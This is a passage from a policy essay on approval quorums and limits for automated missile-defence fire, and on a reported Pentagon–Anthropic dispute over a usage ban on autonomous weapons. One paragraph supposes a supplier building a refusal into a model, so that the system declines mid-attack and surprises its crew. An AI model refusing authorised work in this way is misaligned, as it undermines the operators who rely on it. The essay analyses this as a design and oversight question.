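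A setting should also have the same limits on area, target type and duration as other permissions given in advance. A quorum makes a missed renewal less likely. Suppose a crisis lasts 30 days, the setting needs renewing daily, and each official has a 95% chance of being reachable when renewal is due. If any three of five officials can renew it, the chance of missing at least one renewal is about 3%, compared with 79% for a single official with no deputy. When a setting does expire, the system should return to requiring approval before firing and alert the crew.

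In automatic mode, whoever edits the firing criteria decides what the system shoots at. Requiring several people to approve a change to the automation setting gives little protection if one official can widen the criteria from "ballistic missile on course for the United States" to "any aircraft that does not answer". Changes to the setting and to the criteria should need the same approvals, and the system should record each change where other people can read it.

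A quorum that catches mistakes is fairly easy to assemble, since an FAA official knows about civil flights and a Navy controller knows where the carrier's jets are. Preventing misuse requires members who answer to different superiors, which is much harder to arrange. All the reviewers named in the directive serve under the defence secretary and the President. A fifth signature from the same department would therefore add little protection against a president or defence secretary who wants automatic fire at home. Legal limits, a short maximum duration and prompt notice to Congress would do more.

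The strongest objection to a quorum here is that an enemy could disable it during an attack by cutting the members' links or killing them. The group can address this by approving a fallback beforehand, for instance that the space layer switches to automatic if it loses contact with headquarters and satellites detect several launches. This would be a conditional permission like Japan's, and officials could take weeks to debate its wording before any attack.

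### The missile question put to Anthropic

In early 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic raised the possibility of a supplier acting as an additional approver. In *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor that in early December 2025 the Pentagon's Emil Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's ban on using its models with autonomous weapons. Michael wanted to know whether, because of the ban, Anthropic would refuse to help if its models could stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. According to the report, Amodei's answer outraged him.

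The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a different version from a defence official, who placed the meeting in January, said the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile, and characterized Amodei's reply as being that the Pentagon could call the company. Anthropic denies the official's account, according to *Pentagon accuses Anthropic CEO of a 'God Complex'* on We Got This Covered, an entertainment site that was relaying Washington Post reporting. Two established outlets therefore support the claim that an argument about a missile took place. The account of Amodei's reply comes only from one side's unnamed sources, and they disagree about the month and the missile.

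It is also doubtful that the contract would have blocked such a use. Dean Ball, a former member of the Trump administration quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic and the Department of War*, describes the barred use as weapons that identify, track and kill a human with no human oversight or approval. An interceptor aimed at an incoming warhead isn't meant to kill anybody. Amodei, the chief executive, backed using AI to defend the United States and other democracies in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published two days after the Semafor story.

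If the official's version is right, the Pentagon would have had to call the software company. Against an intercontinental missile that the defence means to hit in midcourse, about 14 minutes remain for a decision, so a call might get through. Michael's other example allows only 90 seconds, which is probably too little time to find the right person and explain the situation. Even a fast answer would be almost no use as a check, because the company would have less information than the first approver. It has no radar and doesn't know where friendly aircraft are, so it can't tell a real warhead from a false track.

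The company knows which inputs its model fails on and how often. That knowledge is useful months before an attack, when officials decide whether to include the model in the system and what it may do there. A supplier could also build a refusal into the model. The refusal would take effect in the time available for a decision, but might surprise a crew in the middle of an attack. The Pentagon could find such refusals by testing, and should treat an untested one as a fault.

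Michael's objection was more about power than decision time. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Michael accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control" the military. That is a strong objection to a veto over individual shots, since voters didn't elect Amodei and can't remove him. It is much weaker against terms that both sides signed in advance, because the government was free to refuse them or buy elsewhere. The Pentagon pressed to remove the terms instead. Liang reports that in January Hegseth had ordered vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits, the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company.
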